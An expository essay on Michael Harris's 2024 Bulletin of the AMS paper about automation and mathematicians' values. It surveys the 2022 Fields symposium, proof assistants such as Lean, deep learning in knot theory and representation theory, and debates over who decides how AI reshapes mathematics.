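# Michael Harris's 2024 essay "Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values"

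## The 2024 Bulletin collection on machines and mathematics

In April and July 2024 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published a collection of papers on the question "Will machines change mathematics?" The machines are computer programs that check proofs, search mathematical data for patterns, or write out arguments in English. One of the papers, *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* (2024), is a twelve-page essay by Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University. In its one-sentence abstract, Harris criticizes his colleagues for failing to "live deliberately", and in particular for ignoring the wider debate over technology and artificial intelligence (AI) when they consider a mechanical future for their subject.

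Harris is a number theorist who works on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. In 2001, he and Richard Taylor proved one of those conjectures, the local Langlands conjecture for GL(n). Non-mathematicians are more likely to know *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015), his book about mathematics as a vocation. Since 2021 he has also written a newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*, about AI and the mechanization of mathematics. Mechanization here means handing any part of a mathematician's work to machines, whether checking proofs, finding them or deciding what questions to ask.

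The *Bulletin* publishes expository articles on current research for mathematicians who may know little about the topic, along with book reviews and short perspectives, according to the remit quoted in Adem (2024), *A Note from the Chief Editor*. The reviews and perspectives are by invitation only, but anyone may submit an expository article, and Adem encourages mathematicians to do so. Its readers come from every specialty and are the people Harris was complaining about.

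### From a symposium to two journal issues

The Fields Institute in Toronto holds a symposium each year around the interests of a recent winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In 2022 that winner was Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who had received the medal in 2018. According to Skuse's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Venkatesh said "We have enough math talks" and asked instead for a meeting on how technology would affect mathematics.

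Venkatesh had already written an essay on the subject by early 2022. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, an article from the year of the symposium, describes the thought experiment that opens the essay. In it, a machine called $\aleph(0)$, or "Alephzero" (a play on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go), teaches itself high-school and college mathematics and then keeps going. The essay was as much about people as about the machine. The Fields Institute's abstract for one symposium talk, *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, credits Venkatesh with drawing attention to how mathematicians negotiate the value of a result and come to agree on it.

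The meeting opened on 17 October 2022 under the title "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research", according to the Fields Institute's *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022). Harris shared the opening remarks with Venkatesh and the institute's director, Kumar Murty. In Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022), Harris writes that he learned ninety minutes beforehand that his few sentences would not fill the time, and that he spoke slowly. During one of the discussions, he said he thought the most immediate danger to human mathematics was the automation of teaching, not research, because universities would have no institutional need for graduate assistants or most of their faculty if software did the teaching.

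Jeremy Avigad, who teaches philosophy and mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, gave the talk that mattered most for Harris's later essay. He ended by calling on mathematicians to live their mathematical lives deliberately, an allusion to *Walden*, in which Henry David Thoreau moves to the woods because he wishes to "live deliberately". Harris liked this enough to promise his readers an entire essay on it. In the abstract of his 2024 *Bulletin* paper, he used the same two words to complain that mathematicians were failing to do so.

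Harris also printed comments from nine participants, all of whom went on to edit the *Bulletin* collection or write for it. The collection therefore continued a conversation among people who had already chosen to spend three days on the subject, and its balance of opinion is poor evidence of what mathematicians in general believed about machines in 2024.

The *Bulletin* commissioned the papers after the symposium, which Skuse describes as their inspiration. Adem names six guest editors: Maia Fraser, who works on both machine learning and geometry at the University of Ottawa; the number theorist Andrew Granville, whom Adem singles out for bringing the project together; the philosopher Colin McLarty; the category theorist Emily Riehl; Venkatesh; and Harris. Harris therefore made his complaint as an editor of the collection as well as a contributor. Granville and Venkatesh also contributed papers,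 and at least one other author thanks Harris for comments on a draft.

The collection's editors warned that a "mindless use of machines" might sweep away pure mathematicians' autonomy and intellectual freedom, which they called "a fragile and precious heritage" (quoted in Martin 2025, the abstract of a seminar at the Newton Institute in Cambridge). Autonomy here is the power of mathematicians to set their own questions, standards and rewards, whatever funders and companies might prefer. Skuse, in *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?*, quotes the collection's call to action, "It is for us to determine how our subject should develop". This makes the large assumption that mathematicians have the power to determine it. A talk to historians of science at the ESHS/HSS Annual Meeting in July 2026 took its title, *A Fragile and Precious Heritage*, from the warning.

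### What the software could do

Mathematicians had used computers for decades by then, mostly to calculate. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, a survey of the technology for the collection, gives an early example from the EDSAC II, which Cambridge bought in 1957. Peter Swinnerton-Dyer ran it overnight to count solutions to equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + x + 37$ modulo small primes. By studying these counts, he and his colleague Bryan Birch arrived at one of the best-known conjectures in the subject. When Buzzard submitted the survey in 2023, he saw software that played some part in the reasoning as a new development.

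Take proof assistants. A proof assistant is a program that checks, step by step, a proof that somebody has written in a formal language, with rules as strict as those of a programming language. Avigad, in *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2024), dates the first ones to around 1970; Lean is the one that mathematicians now mention most. Rewriting ordinary definitions, theorems and proofs in such a language is called formalization. One of Buzzard's examples is the school identity for $(x+y)^3$. In Lean, with its mathematics library loaded, the claim and its proof look like this:

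```
example (x y : ℝ) : (x + y)^3 = x^3 + 3*x^2*y + 3*x*y^2 + y^3 := by
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` states the claim, for any two real numbers. The word `ring` calls a tactic, a small program that fills in steps too tedious for a person to write. Here, multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, and collecting them takes many separate uses of rules like $a+b=b+a$ and $ab=ba$, all of which Lean checks. Changing one of the 3s to a 2 makes Lean report an error.

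To formalize a serious theorem, the user has to type in the ideas, which takes far longer than writing an ordinary paper. A team under Georges Gonthier spent six years on the Feit–Thompson theorem, a landmark result about finite groups. Formalization gives a degree of certainty that referees cannot always offer. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack balls, their proof relied on a large computer calculation, and the *Annals of Mathematics* would print it only with a disclaimer that the referees were not fully certain of it. Hales responded by getting a team to formalize the whole proof, and the disclaimer has since been removed.

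Formalization can also improve the mathematics. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led a project to formalize a hard recent theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean. Because the software tracked exactly which facts the argument used, the team discovered that the proof could do without the stable homotopy groups of spheres, a large body of theory on which the original version depended. Formalization thus helped people understand why the theorem holds, in addition to confirming that it does.

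Deep learning trains a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function reproduces most of a table of known inputs and outputs. Researchers hold back some of the table, perhaps a tenth, to test whether the function also works on cases it wasn't trained on.

The best-known example concerns knots. A knot, for a mathematician, is a closed loop of string in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one moves the string without cutting it. The signature $\sigma(K)$ of a knot $K$ is an invariant that is always a whole number. Other invariants, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot and vary continuously. In 2021 two Oxford mathematicians and two DeepMind researchers trained a network on a huge table of invariants, covering nearly two million known knots and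 another million random ones by Skuse's count, and it predicted the signature accurately from the geometric quantities. Nobody could make sense of the function it had arrived at. But the computer scientists could tell which few inputs mattered most to the prediction, and with that clue the mathematicians guessed at a formula. The guess was false. They tried again and proved the next one: there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot (one whose surrounding space has a particular kind of curved geometry),

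$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Half the slope approximates the signature. The approximation can be bad only if the volume is large or the injectivity radius is small. The injectivity radius roughly measures how much room there is in the tightest part of the space.

People used the network's output as a hint about where to look, then formulated the statement and proved it themselves. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have produced the same hint. The method is also less suited to some areas of mathematics. Buzzard passes on an observation by Geordie Williamson, a mathematician in Sydney who has worked with DeepMind, that a photograph of a bicycle still shows a bicycle after you alter one pixel, whereas in number theory a tiny alteration can change everything.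 For example, you can completely understand the rational solutions of $y^2 = x^3 + 37$ and still know nothing about those of $y^2 = x^3 + 38$.

Networks can also search for counterexamples. Adam Wagner used one to test a 2010 conjecture about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The conjecture set a minimum for the sum of two quantities computed from any connected graph. Wagner's program repeatedly modified graphs on 19 points to lower the sum, until it found one whose sum was below the minimum. Nobody needs to interpret the network here, since anyone can compute the sum from the graph.

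Large language models, such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Buzzard writes that if you ask one to prove that there are infinitely many primes, it will produce some version of Euclid's proof: take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1, and the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list. It is also true that infinitely many primes end in 7, but this is much harder to prove. When asked for a proof, ChatGPT adapted Euclid's argument by multiplying the listed primes together, multiplying by 10 and adding 7. It then wrote that the result must have a prime factor ending in 7, which is false, since a list containing only 17 gives 177, or 3 × 59.

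The output read like a proof but could contain false statements. A wrong answer in a multiple-choice exam loses one mark, but a single false statement in a long proof invalidates the whole argument. Buzzard discusses an obvious remedy, having the model write in the language of a proof assistant, which would detect the false step at once. Meta and OpenAI had both obtained some proofs of olympiad-level problems in this way.

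When the collection appeared, Adem cited as a reason for serious thought a Google DeepMind system that could solve geometry problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Buzzard rated AI systems that wrote formal proofs at about the level of a strong schoolchild or an average first-year undergraduate. He expected an olympiad gold medal to take at least a few more years, and called the idea of machines proving deep conjectures by themselves "science fiction" for the moment. AI systems have since far surpassed all of this. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. By October, Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, rated such systems above the best human mathematicians at proving results.

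### The contributors

On 20 February 2024, Chambert-Loir (2024) listed most of the April contents in *Bulletin of the AMS issue*, a post to the Lean users' discussion forum, and described the issue as one on proof assistants and the automation of mathematics. The issue is broader than that. Three papers are mainly about proof assistants. Avigad describes how they and related tools can help people do mathematics. Commelin and Topaz borrow from software engineering the habit of specifying what each part of a large project must do before anyone builds it. Michael Shulman writes about alternative logical foundations for mathematics and how proof assistants relate to them. The papers on AI include Buzzard's survey, Williamson's paper on whether deep learning is a useful tool for the pure mathematician, and Davis's on word problems and the common sense a reader needs to solve them.

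The July issue included contributors from fields further from mathematics. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2024), by Simon DeDeo, a social scientist at Carnegie Mellon, takes its title from Venkatesh's imaginary machine. It considers the effects automated proof would have on mathematicians' judgement of how one piece of mathematics bears on another, on the mistakes they make, and on their sense of what their theorems are about. The anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame examines standards of proof and the division of labour in *Automated mathematics and the reconfiguration of proof and labor* (2024).

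The remaining four papers, from April, are more concerned with mathematicians than with any particular tool. Venkatesh wrote on automation and mathematical research, the theme of the essay that led to the collection, and Granville wrote on proof "in the time of machines". In *How machines can make mathematics more congressive*, Cheng (2024) hopes that technology will do this without making human mathematicians redundant. "Congressive" is Cheng's word for collaborative as opposed to competitive. The fourth paper is Harris's essay.

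## Harris's case: values, understanding and who decides

In the abstract of *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values*, Harris accuses mathematicians of failing to "live deliberately" without giving his reasoning. He gives it elsewhere: in an essay from about 2017, slides and a talk from 2020 and 2021, posts in his newsletter, and a magazine essay from June 2026. A case put together from these sources may differ in order and emphasis from the one in the *Bulletin*.

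In *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, his slides for a week of a university course, Harris (2020) complained that most articles on the subject are about whether mechanization is good or bad and whether it will work. He thought they left out the underlying questions of what the good of mathematics is, what end the machines would be working toward, and who benefits.

### What mathematics is for

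In October 2016 Harris attended a panel on "Embodied AI" at the New York Psychoanalytic Institute, where someone said that robots would probably replace a large share of human workers. Harris asked whether this process, which the speakers regarded as inevitable, should be subject to democratic oversight. A historian answered with the story of Gandhi's promotion of handloom weaving, which he considered noble but futile.

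A few months later, in *Do Mathematicians Have Responsibilities?*, Harris concluded that the panelists assumed people work to "get the job done", which would mean that anything else that gets it done can replace them. He thought the Fields medallist Paul Cohen had made the same mistake in the 1970s, when he told the mathematician Reuben Hersh that computers would replace mathematicians.

Harris (2021) set out a choice between two views of mathematics in a talk called *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* The title refers to an imagined future in which every proof needs a machine's approval. If mathematics is a means to an end, somebody should name the end and explain why machines are more reliable at reaching it. If it is an end in itself, "a way of being human", somebody should say what its value is and whether machines could share it.

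Harris questions the claim that computers will soon "beat humans" at mathematics. A computer beats people at chess by winning games, but it is less clear what counts as winning at mathematics. Harris quotes a survey by the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes of what proofs are for. Proofs verify that a statement is true, which a proof assistant can do, but they also explain why it is true, introduce new techniques, organize results into a theory and let mathematicians communicate with each other. Harris argues that predictions of machines beating humans make sense only to someone who thinks both that proof is the main purpose of mathematics and that a human proof is an approximation to a formal one.

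I don't think this follows, because a forecaster could predict that machines will also explain and build theories. But Harris is right that the forecaster has to say which of these things the prediction covers.

Harris also questions what mathematicians mean by "better". Buzzard likes that Lean rejects the intuitive argument, using triangles, that the derivative of sine is cosine, because this teaches undergraduates what a proof is. Harris guesses that the triangle argument was the proof for most of the eighteenth century. He says anyone who considers its nineteenth-century replacement better should be able to explain why.

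Harris doesn't believe that logic can settle such disputes. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a newsletter post from August, Harris (2026) describes commitment to a set of values as a political decision, in Aristotle's sense of a decision about the common good, which nobody can deduce from axioms. He can therefore demand only that his colleagues work out what they value, and a mathematician who decides, after reflection, to want as many true theorems as possible, as fast as possible, has met that demand.

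### Understanding and the market

Harris thinks the purpose of mathematics is understanding. In the 2021 talk he imagines asking ten experts to write out Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a sequence of logical deductions. They would produce ten different versions, and each would be right to call theirs Wiles's proof. The experts share a grasp of how the argument works that no single written version captures. He suggests that the goal of mathematics is "to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics", meaning informal ideas about what ought to be true and why. Mathematicians then use the heuristics to find new rigorous proofs.

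If machines take over the painstaking part of refereeing, perhaps nobody except the author will need to understand a proof. Buzzard has pointed out that most of us don't know how our telephones work either. Harris asks whether the analogy is adequate, and on his view of mathematics it isn't. People can use a telephone and leave understanding it to engineers, but they can't leave understanding a theorem to somebody else if that understanding is what they want from it.

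Harris also wrote in his 2020 slides that what pure mathematicians value in their work is an "understanding whose value is not determined by the logic of the market". Users of Lean discussed this sentence on their public forum, where one of them, Filippo Nuccio, objected in August 2021 that Harris had no right to speak for all mathematicians. In *Replies to my fan mail*, Harris (2022) agreed that Nuccio was "absolutely right". Eleven months before Nuccio's objection, he had already condemned the sentence as an "abusive and rather underhanded" way of defining pure mathematicians by an unrealistic ideal. He still thought it contained more than a kernel of truth.

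The same post distinguishes a value from a point of view. Formalization as a value can be interesting, enlightening or fun, and Harris has no quarrel with people who find it so, though it bores him. People who hold it as a point of view insist that mathematicians are wrong not to adopt it and will eventually have to. But the distinction applies equally to Harris. "I do mathematics for the understanding" is a value, but he has continued to express the point of view that mathematics is for understanding. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) states flatly that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

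Some evidence suggests that many colleagues agree. In 2026 Harris reported that nine out of ten of his department's grant proposals to the National Science Foundation that year used the word "understand" in the abstract. This evidence comes from only one department, though, and people write grant proposals to please funders.

### Who decides

The word "permitted" in the title of the 2021 talk raises the question of who gives permission. As a precedent, Harris cites the professional technical typists who used to prepare mathematical manuscripts. Mathematicians now do this themselves in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and the typists' job has disappeared. As far as Harris can tell, publishers made the decision and the leaders of the profession went along with it. He suspects that formal proofs could also start as a convenience and become an obligation.

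With AI, the parties making decisions are much richer. Harris wrote in 2022 that he would have been happy to finish one of his own projects with the help of a deep-learning system. Then he learned indirectly that a colleague shared his reservations about DeepMind's work with mathematicians but couldn't say so in public because of a non-disclosure agreement with a prominent Silicon Valley company. Harris decided to have nothing to do with Google or its neighbours. The story is second-hand and about an unnamed person, but non-disclosure agreements make better evidence hard to get.

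Harris also worries about the defense industry. The *New York Times* report *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (2023) mentions his unease that a National Academies workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning included a speaker from Booz Allen Hamilton, a military and intelligence contractor. One speaker is evidence that the industry is interested in this research, but is far from enough to show that it controls it.

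### An example: Harris on Terence Tao

Harris applies these ideas in most detail to an article by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao's *Machine-Assisted Proof* opened the January 2025 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. In *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a newsletter post from the month before, Harris (2024) allows that Tao makes a pretty good case for the technology's usefulness, but objects to what Tao leaves out.

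Tao sees no reason why software could not take over pages of calculation "as technology advances". Harris objects that this makes the technology sound like "a self-driving tank or bulldozer". Technology advances because companies, investors and governments pay people to advance it, for reasons of their own. If Tao had written "if Google and its competitors go on paying for it", a reader might wonder what they want in return and whether mathematicians should agree to it.

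The other phrase is "project managers". Tao expects large collaborations to become common in mathematics, as they already are in other sciences and software. Some people would divide a project into small pieces, and others would work on individual pieces without necessarily being able to understand the whole. Harris asks why the people in charge should be project managers, a term from corporate life, when they could be conductors, choreographers or team leaders.

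A contributor who can't understand the whole project misses out on what Harris thinks mathematics is for. He compares this division of labour to the one the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used to produce enormous tables of logarithms. De Prony set up a hierarchy with a few distinguished mathematicians at the top and many workers who could only add and subtract at the bottom, and he noticed that the least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. Harris had already asked in his 2020 slides which level today's distinguished mathematicians expect to occupy.

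"As technology advances" is a stock phrase and weak evidence of Tao's philosophy. He evidently knows that people make choices about technology. In a London lecture in July 2024, which Harris also quotes, Tao said that academics couldn't compete with private industry in building the biggest models, and suggested public funding for smaller ones that could run on a laboratory's own computer.

Tao also has a good reason for dividing up the work. In an ordinary collaboration, everyone has to trust everyone else's mathematics, which limits its size. When a proof assistant checks each piece, strangers can contribute, including people without advanced training. The comparison with de Prony's workers is a warning about what formalization projects might become, but it describes current ones poorly, since de Prony's workers were doing a job and volunteers can leave when a project stops being fun.

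Harris's complaint about omissions is stronger. According to Harris, the *Notices* article doesn't mention AI's environmental impact, and Tao alludes to it once in the London lecture, when he calls current models energy-intensive. Harris proposes that applications for grants to mechanize mathematics include energy ratings, like those on new appliances, and estimates of water use and carbon emissions.

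In January 2025 Harris took the argument to the American mathematicians' annual meeting, in a talk that *Silicon Reckoner* lists as "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" By July 2026 Tao sounded rather more like Harris. Scientific American reported that Tao, in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, said AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Harris attended the congress and was still frustrated. He found that speakers uniformly treated AI as a "massive exogenous force" rather than as the product of decisions by a few very rich and powerful people.

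### Paying for mathematics

In *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*, the science journalist Horgan (2023) is sympathetic to Harris's picture of mathematics as a free, creative activity. But he points out that the funders who pay mathematicians, such as Google and the National Security Agency, value mathematics primarily for its applications. If machines can supply those applications, he thinks, mathematicians' preferences are irrelevant.

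In 2021, Harris discussed one possible reply, that perhaps society should maintain a community of people who can think mathematically in case of emergencies such as pandemics. He finds this argument awkward, since emergencies don't require much number theory and mathematicians don't see themselves as a fire brigade. He would rather defend mathematics as people defend the humanities, but he worries about sounding elitist and leaves open whether such a defense would work for mathematics. He therefore argues that mathematics is worth doing but gives little reason why people outside the field should pay for it.

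At the 2026 congress, Harris told Thomas Hales, who led the formalization of the Kepler proof, that he was thinking of stipulating that nobody may formalize his future articles. Hales called this irresponsible and suggested that Harris's example would ultimately license industry to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. Harris considers that exceedingly remote and expects formalized mathematics to accompany autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In Harris's account, neither man gives much evidence for his forecast. Both could be right about how formalization will be used, since software that checks an airplane's control system can presumably check a missile's.

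### If machines can do it

Some of Harris's arguments are about what machines can't do, and others are about what people shouldn't want, though he doesn't always separate the two. The arguments about machines have held up less well. The 2020 slides include a historian's summary of his view that every step of a proof is the same to a computer, so it can't pick out the key idea without a person's direction. That was a reasonable description of programs that search through logical transformations, but it is a bad description of current language models, which can write a proof in English and identify which step matters.

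In 2022 he also expected formalization and AI to remain of marginal interest to mathematicians, though he said he couldn't predict what would happen if the tech industry put in enough money. As late as August 2026 he suspected that the models' mathematical ability owed a lot to hidden work by human mathematicians. Tony Feng, a mathematician who has used the leading models extensively, told him that people overestimate the contribution of such work, and that to a first approximation the ability "arises naturally out of statistical pattern matching at huge scale".

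If machines can do all of mathematics, the claim that mathematicians should decide what their work is for still stands, and becomes more pressing. The claim that mathematics can be an end in itself also stands, since people still play chess even though computers play it better. But nobody has to pay people to play chess, and mathematics could likewise keep its value while the profession disappears.

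The claim about understanding can be read in two ways. If what matters is that people have understanding, a machine that explains its proofs well could provide more of it than human mathematicians ever did, and Harris would have a reason to welcome the machine. If what matters is that people work things out for themselves, no machine can do that for them, however capable it is. The claim about institutions gets stronger, since whoever owns the machines would have a great deal of power over what mathematics gets done.

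### "Knowledge Collapse"

Harris's essay "Knowledge Collapse", which Boston Review published in June 2026, leans toward working things out for oneself. It opens with the mathematician Stefaan Vaes telling the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians do what they do because they like it. Harris calls mathematical research a rare remaining example of "unalienated labor", a term from the Marxist tradition that roughly means work people do for their own purposes, without surrendering the results to an employer.

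His example of the opposite is an email his department received in January 2026, in which a firm called Handshake AI offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. The results would belong to whoever commissioned the project. Harris compares this to the piecework of people who label images online for less than $2 an hour. The pay is a hundred times higher, but the worker has the same relation to the product. A salaried professor can decline the offer, though, while image labellers may not be able to afford to turn down work.

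Understanding is still central to the essay, but Harris is more careful about it and doesn't insist that an AI can't understand mathematics. He surveys recent attempts by philosophers to define mathematical understanding, for example as the ability to reconstruct the plan behind a proof or to carry out certain kinds of reasoning. The philosophers disagree, and he observes that whether an AI understands mathematics may depend on whose definition you prefer.

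Harris has become bolder about the market. He writes that proofs, diagrams and definitions must be freely available or "they don't count as mathematics", so in his view mathematics is a gift economy with no trade secrets. This looks like another definition of the kind he apologized for in 2022. Mathematicians at intelligence agencies prove things they can't publish, and it seems odd to say they aren't doing mathematics. Sharing results also doesn't keep commerce out of mathematics, since a company can give away a theorem and sell access to the machine that proved it.

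The title comes from a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In their model, relying too heavily on AI agents to solve particular problems can eventually destroy all human knowledge. Harris thinks a different collapse is more realistic for mathematics in the near term, in which language models produce plausible papers faster than referees can check them. Requiring a formal version of every paper would deal with the errors, but somebody would still have to confirm that the formal version expresses the same understanding as the one people read.

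Harris also gives a better answer about practical uses than he did in 2021, at least for one problem, the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 implies that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, distributed as randomly as possible. Some people say that a proof could matter for encryption. Harris replies that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis numerically to far greater accuracy than any physical theory behind modern technology, which is good enough for every commercial purpose. He thinks AI companies wanted a proof because they regarded mathematics as a step toward artificial general intelligence, and the hypothesis as a trophy that would attract investment.

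He added that many mathematicians imagined an AI proof as a nightmare, a million lines long, that would mean the defeat of human understanding. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean in place of a traditional paper, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted it.

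By Harris's own account of mathematics, this needn't be a defeat. If the goal is to turn rigorous proofs into heuristics, mathematicians have just received a great deal of material to work with. The truth of the theorem is a separate matter from whether they can get any understanding out of that material, and whether they will do so themselves or ask Claude.

"Knowledge Collapse" ends optimistically. Harris points to small projects that use AI without commercial products, including one that ran a hundred-line algorithm on a laptop. He also quotes the Leiden Declaration, which he co-authored, on how mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI in their research. They do have that choice over their own research, but no mathematician could have stopped Alpöge and Claude from proving the Riemann hypothesis by declining to use AI.

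## What Avigad, Venkatesh, Williamson and others argued

In *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values*, Harris charges that his colleagues ignore the wider debate over technology. The other contributors to the *Bulletin* collection should be more likely than most mathematicians to engage with that debate, since they had at least agreed to write about machines. If even they ignore it, the charge probably holds for mathematicians in general. Harris may still be right about everyone else if these contributors do engage with it.

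### More of the same mathematics

The collection is about whether machines will change mathematics, and Avigad thinks there is a good case that they won't. In *Mathematics and the formal turn* he observes that mathematics has always been about finding abstractions that help people think efficiently, communicate precisely, solve hard problems and agree on whether a claim is justified. He welcomes technology if it helps with these things, and says people who use it for something else are "probably not doing mathematics". He then lists eighteen ways proof assistants and related tools can help.

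Thomas Bloom proved that any set containing a positive share of all whole numbers has finitely many members whose reciprocals add up to exactly 1 (as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 do). Within a few months, while the paper was still under review, he and Bhavik Mehta had a version of the proof that Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted.

But Avigad also reports some evidence that checking isn't what mathematicians most need. At a conference in 2023, he asked a panel to name the main challenges facing mathematics, leaving technology aside. Venkatesh worried about the size of the literature, and Emily Riehl agreed, adding that editors and referees struggle with the number of submissions. Sophie Morel was the only panelist who put correctness first.

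Shared libraries are a better argument for formalization. If someone removes an assumption from a fifty-year-old theorem, nobody is going to read every paper that used the old version to see which theorems could drop the assumption too. One contributor to Lean's library points out that a program flags those theorems automatically there. Avigad hopes that formal libraries will also improve searching, since an ordinary search engine can't tell that the result you need follows easily from one stated differently.

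Formalization also changes how people collaborate. In two large Lean projects, participants kept an online chart of the whole proof. A blue border meant that a statement was ready to formalize, and a green background meant that its proof was finished. Newcomers could ask for help on a forum with almost 7,000 subscribers and often got an answer within seconds.

Avigad gives an example of formalization helping a mathematician understand a proof, and Harris thinks understanding is what mathematics is for. Peter Scholze, whose theorem was formalized in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, wrote that he hadn't understood why his own argument worked until the formalizers had to deal with some convex geometry. He then saw that the key step turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers. Avigad concedes that spending enough time with any proof might have the same effect.

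The appeal to tradition is weaker than the examples. If using a machine for new purposes doesn't count as mathematics, then by definition machines won't change mathematics. Avigad doesn't hold strictly to this view, since he also expects the technology to change people's idea of what doing mathematics means, and he asks how departments should reward young mathematicians who formalize.

Avigad says little in 2024 about the wider debate. He cites a book on the failures of educational technology for its warning that even online programming courses tend to favour better-off students, and he mentions the "dark side" of social media. He names Amazon, Apple and Facebook as companies that use formal methods to check their code, but doesn't ask what such companies might want from mathematicians. Harris's charge is therefore mostly fair, which is a little awkward because Avigad himself had urged mathematicians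 to live deliberately.

It would be unfair to repeat the charge a year later. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) imagines the mayor of a growing town who asks ChatGPT to design a bridge. The engineers will want calculations they can check. The council also has to decide whether to make room for cyclists, how to weigh environmental damage, and what to do if the bridge benefits some residents and harms others. Its members don't yet know what they want, and they need measurements, costs and projections to work it out together. Avigad thinks that if they leave this reasoning to AI, they give up something fundamental to being human.

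Avigad's bridge example is a good argument for teaching mathematics to local officials, but it only partly justifies paying people to do research in number theory, which a council doesn't need. He recognizes that the usual fallback, that mathematics is beautiful, won't persuade people who don't enjoy it.

By March 2026 Avigad was worried about mathematicians' jobs. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad 2026), he tells his colleagues that AI will soon prove theorems better than they can. Many of them have jobs because they teach engineers, business students and others, who can already get AI to do the homework. If mathematicians don't teach engineers to solve problems with AI, engineering departments won't need their courses. Some colleagues take comfort that professional chess players have survived, but he replies that schools don't require children to play chess for thirteen years.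 Avigad now agrees with Harris, who said in 2022 that the automation of teaching was the most immediate danger.

Avigad's remedy is for mathematicians to "own" the use of AI by helping to deploy the technology and shape it to their purposes. He runs an institute, funded by the National Science Foundation, that promotes these tools, and he admits that he may be complicit in the disruption. In 2024 he wrote that technology wouldn't change mathematics because "only we can do that". Now he writes that "AI is here whether we like it or not". Harris objects to this sort of phrase because it leaves out the people who put AI here. Avigad does mention the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, but he chose to write about the profession.

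### A user's account

Williamson's *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) reads like a review of deep learning by someone who has used it. He says at the start that he began working with DeepMind in 2020, and he concludes that deep learning is hard to use but sometimes worth the trouble.

One of Williamson's failures involved a simple task, deciding whether a list of ten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. There are only 1,024 such lists, but a basic neural network trained on the answers for a tenth of them won't reliably get the others right. Changing any one digit changes the answer, and the same sensitivity to small changes makes number theory hard for networks. Williamson and two colleagues also tried the Möbius function, which for many whole numbers records whether the number of prime factors is even or odd, and had little success.

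Another experiment shows how much a network's success depends on how its user represents the data. The network was given orderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$, such as 2, 4, 1, 3, and had to predict one of two sets. The "right descent set" contains the positions where the next number is smaller, here only the second. The "left descent set" contains each number $i$ for which $i+1$ appears earlier, here 1 and 3. With $n=35$, the network learned to predict right descent sets accurately in a few seconds, but after much more training it still struggled to get a single left descent set correct. When each ordering is instead entered as a grid of 0s and 1s, the two tasks are equally easy for the network.

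The tool did help with a conjecture from the early 1980s in Williamson's own field, representation theory. Each pair of permutations has a graph, which is easy to define but looks complicated, and a polynomial, which looks simple but is hard to compute. The conjecture is that the graph determines the polynomial. A network trained on about 20,000 graphs predicted the polynomials with about 98% accuracy, which is reasonable evidence that some rule exists but doesn't show what it is. The researchers then examined which parts of a graph most influenced the prediction, and saw structures resembling higher-dimensional cubes. After considerable work, this led them to a new conjecture that would imply the old one for all permutations.

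Williamson calls ChatGPT and other large language models the "elephant in the room" and says that he will ignore them entirely. Buzzard also avoids predictions, saying that nobody knows how far things will go. He asks whether computers will reason, and gives two reasons why success at chess and Go might not carry over to mathematics. A program can't easily tell whether it's getting closer to a proof, because nobody knows how to score a partial one, and it has infinitely many possible moves at each step.

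Harris's criticism is of people who contemplate a mechanical future, so it doesn't quite fit two authors who decline to do so. Harris might reply that declining leaves the subject to others. But Buzzard's closing point about institutions is close to Harris's own. Much of the research comes from technology companies and computer science departments, few mathematics departments have hired people who do it, and he thinks it essential that mathematicians stay involved so that experts guide the field.

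Williamson has changed his mind more than anyone else here. He gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 and released the notes, *AI and humanity's long conversation*, in October (Williamson, 2026). In them he recalls that when he started preparing the lecture in May, he planned several slides to convince mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful, but the slides soon became unnecessary. He now regards it as "wishful thinking" to expect the AI companies to lose interest and let mathematics return to normal.

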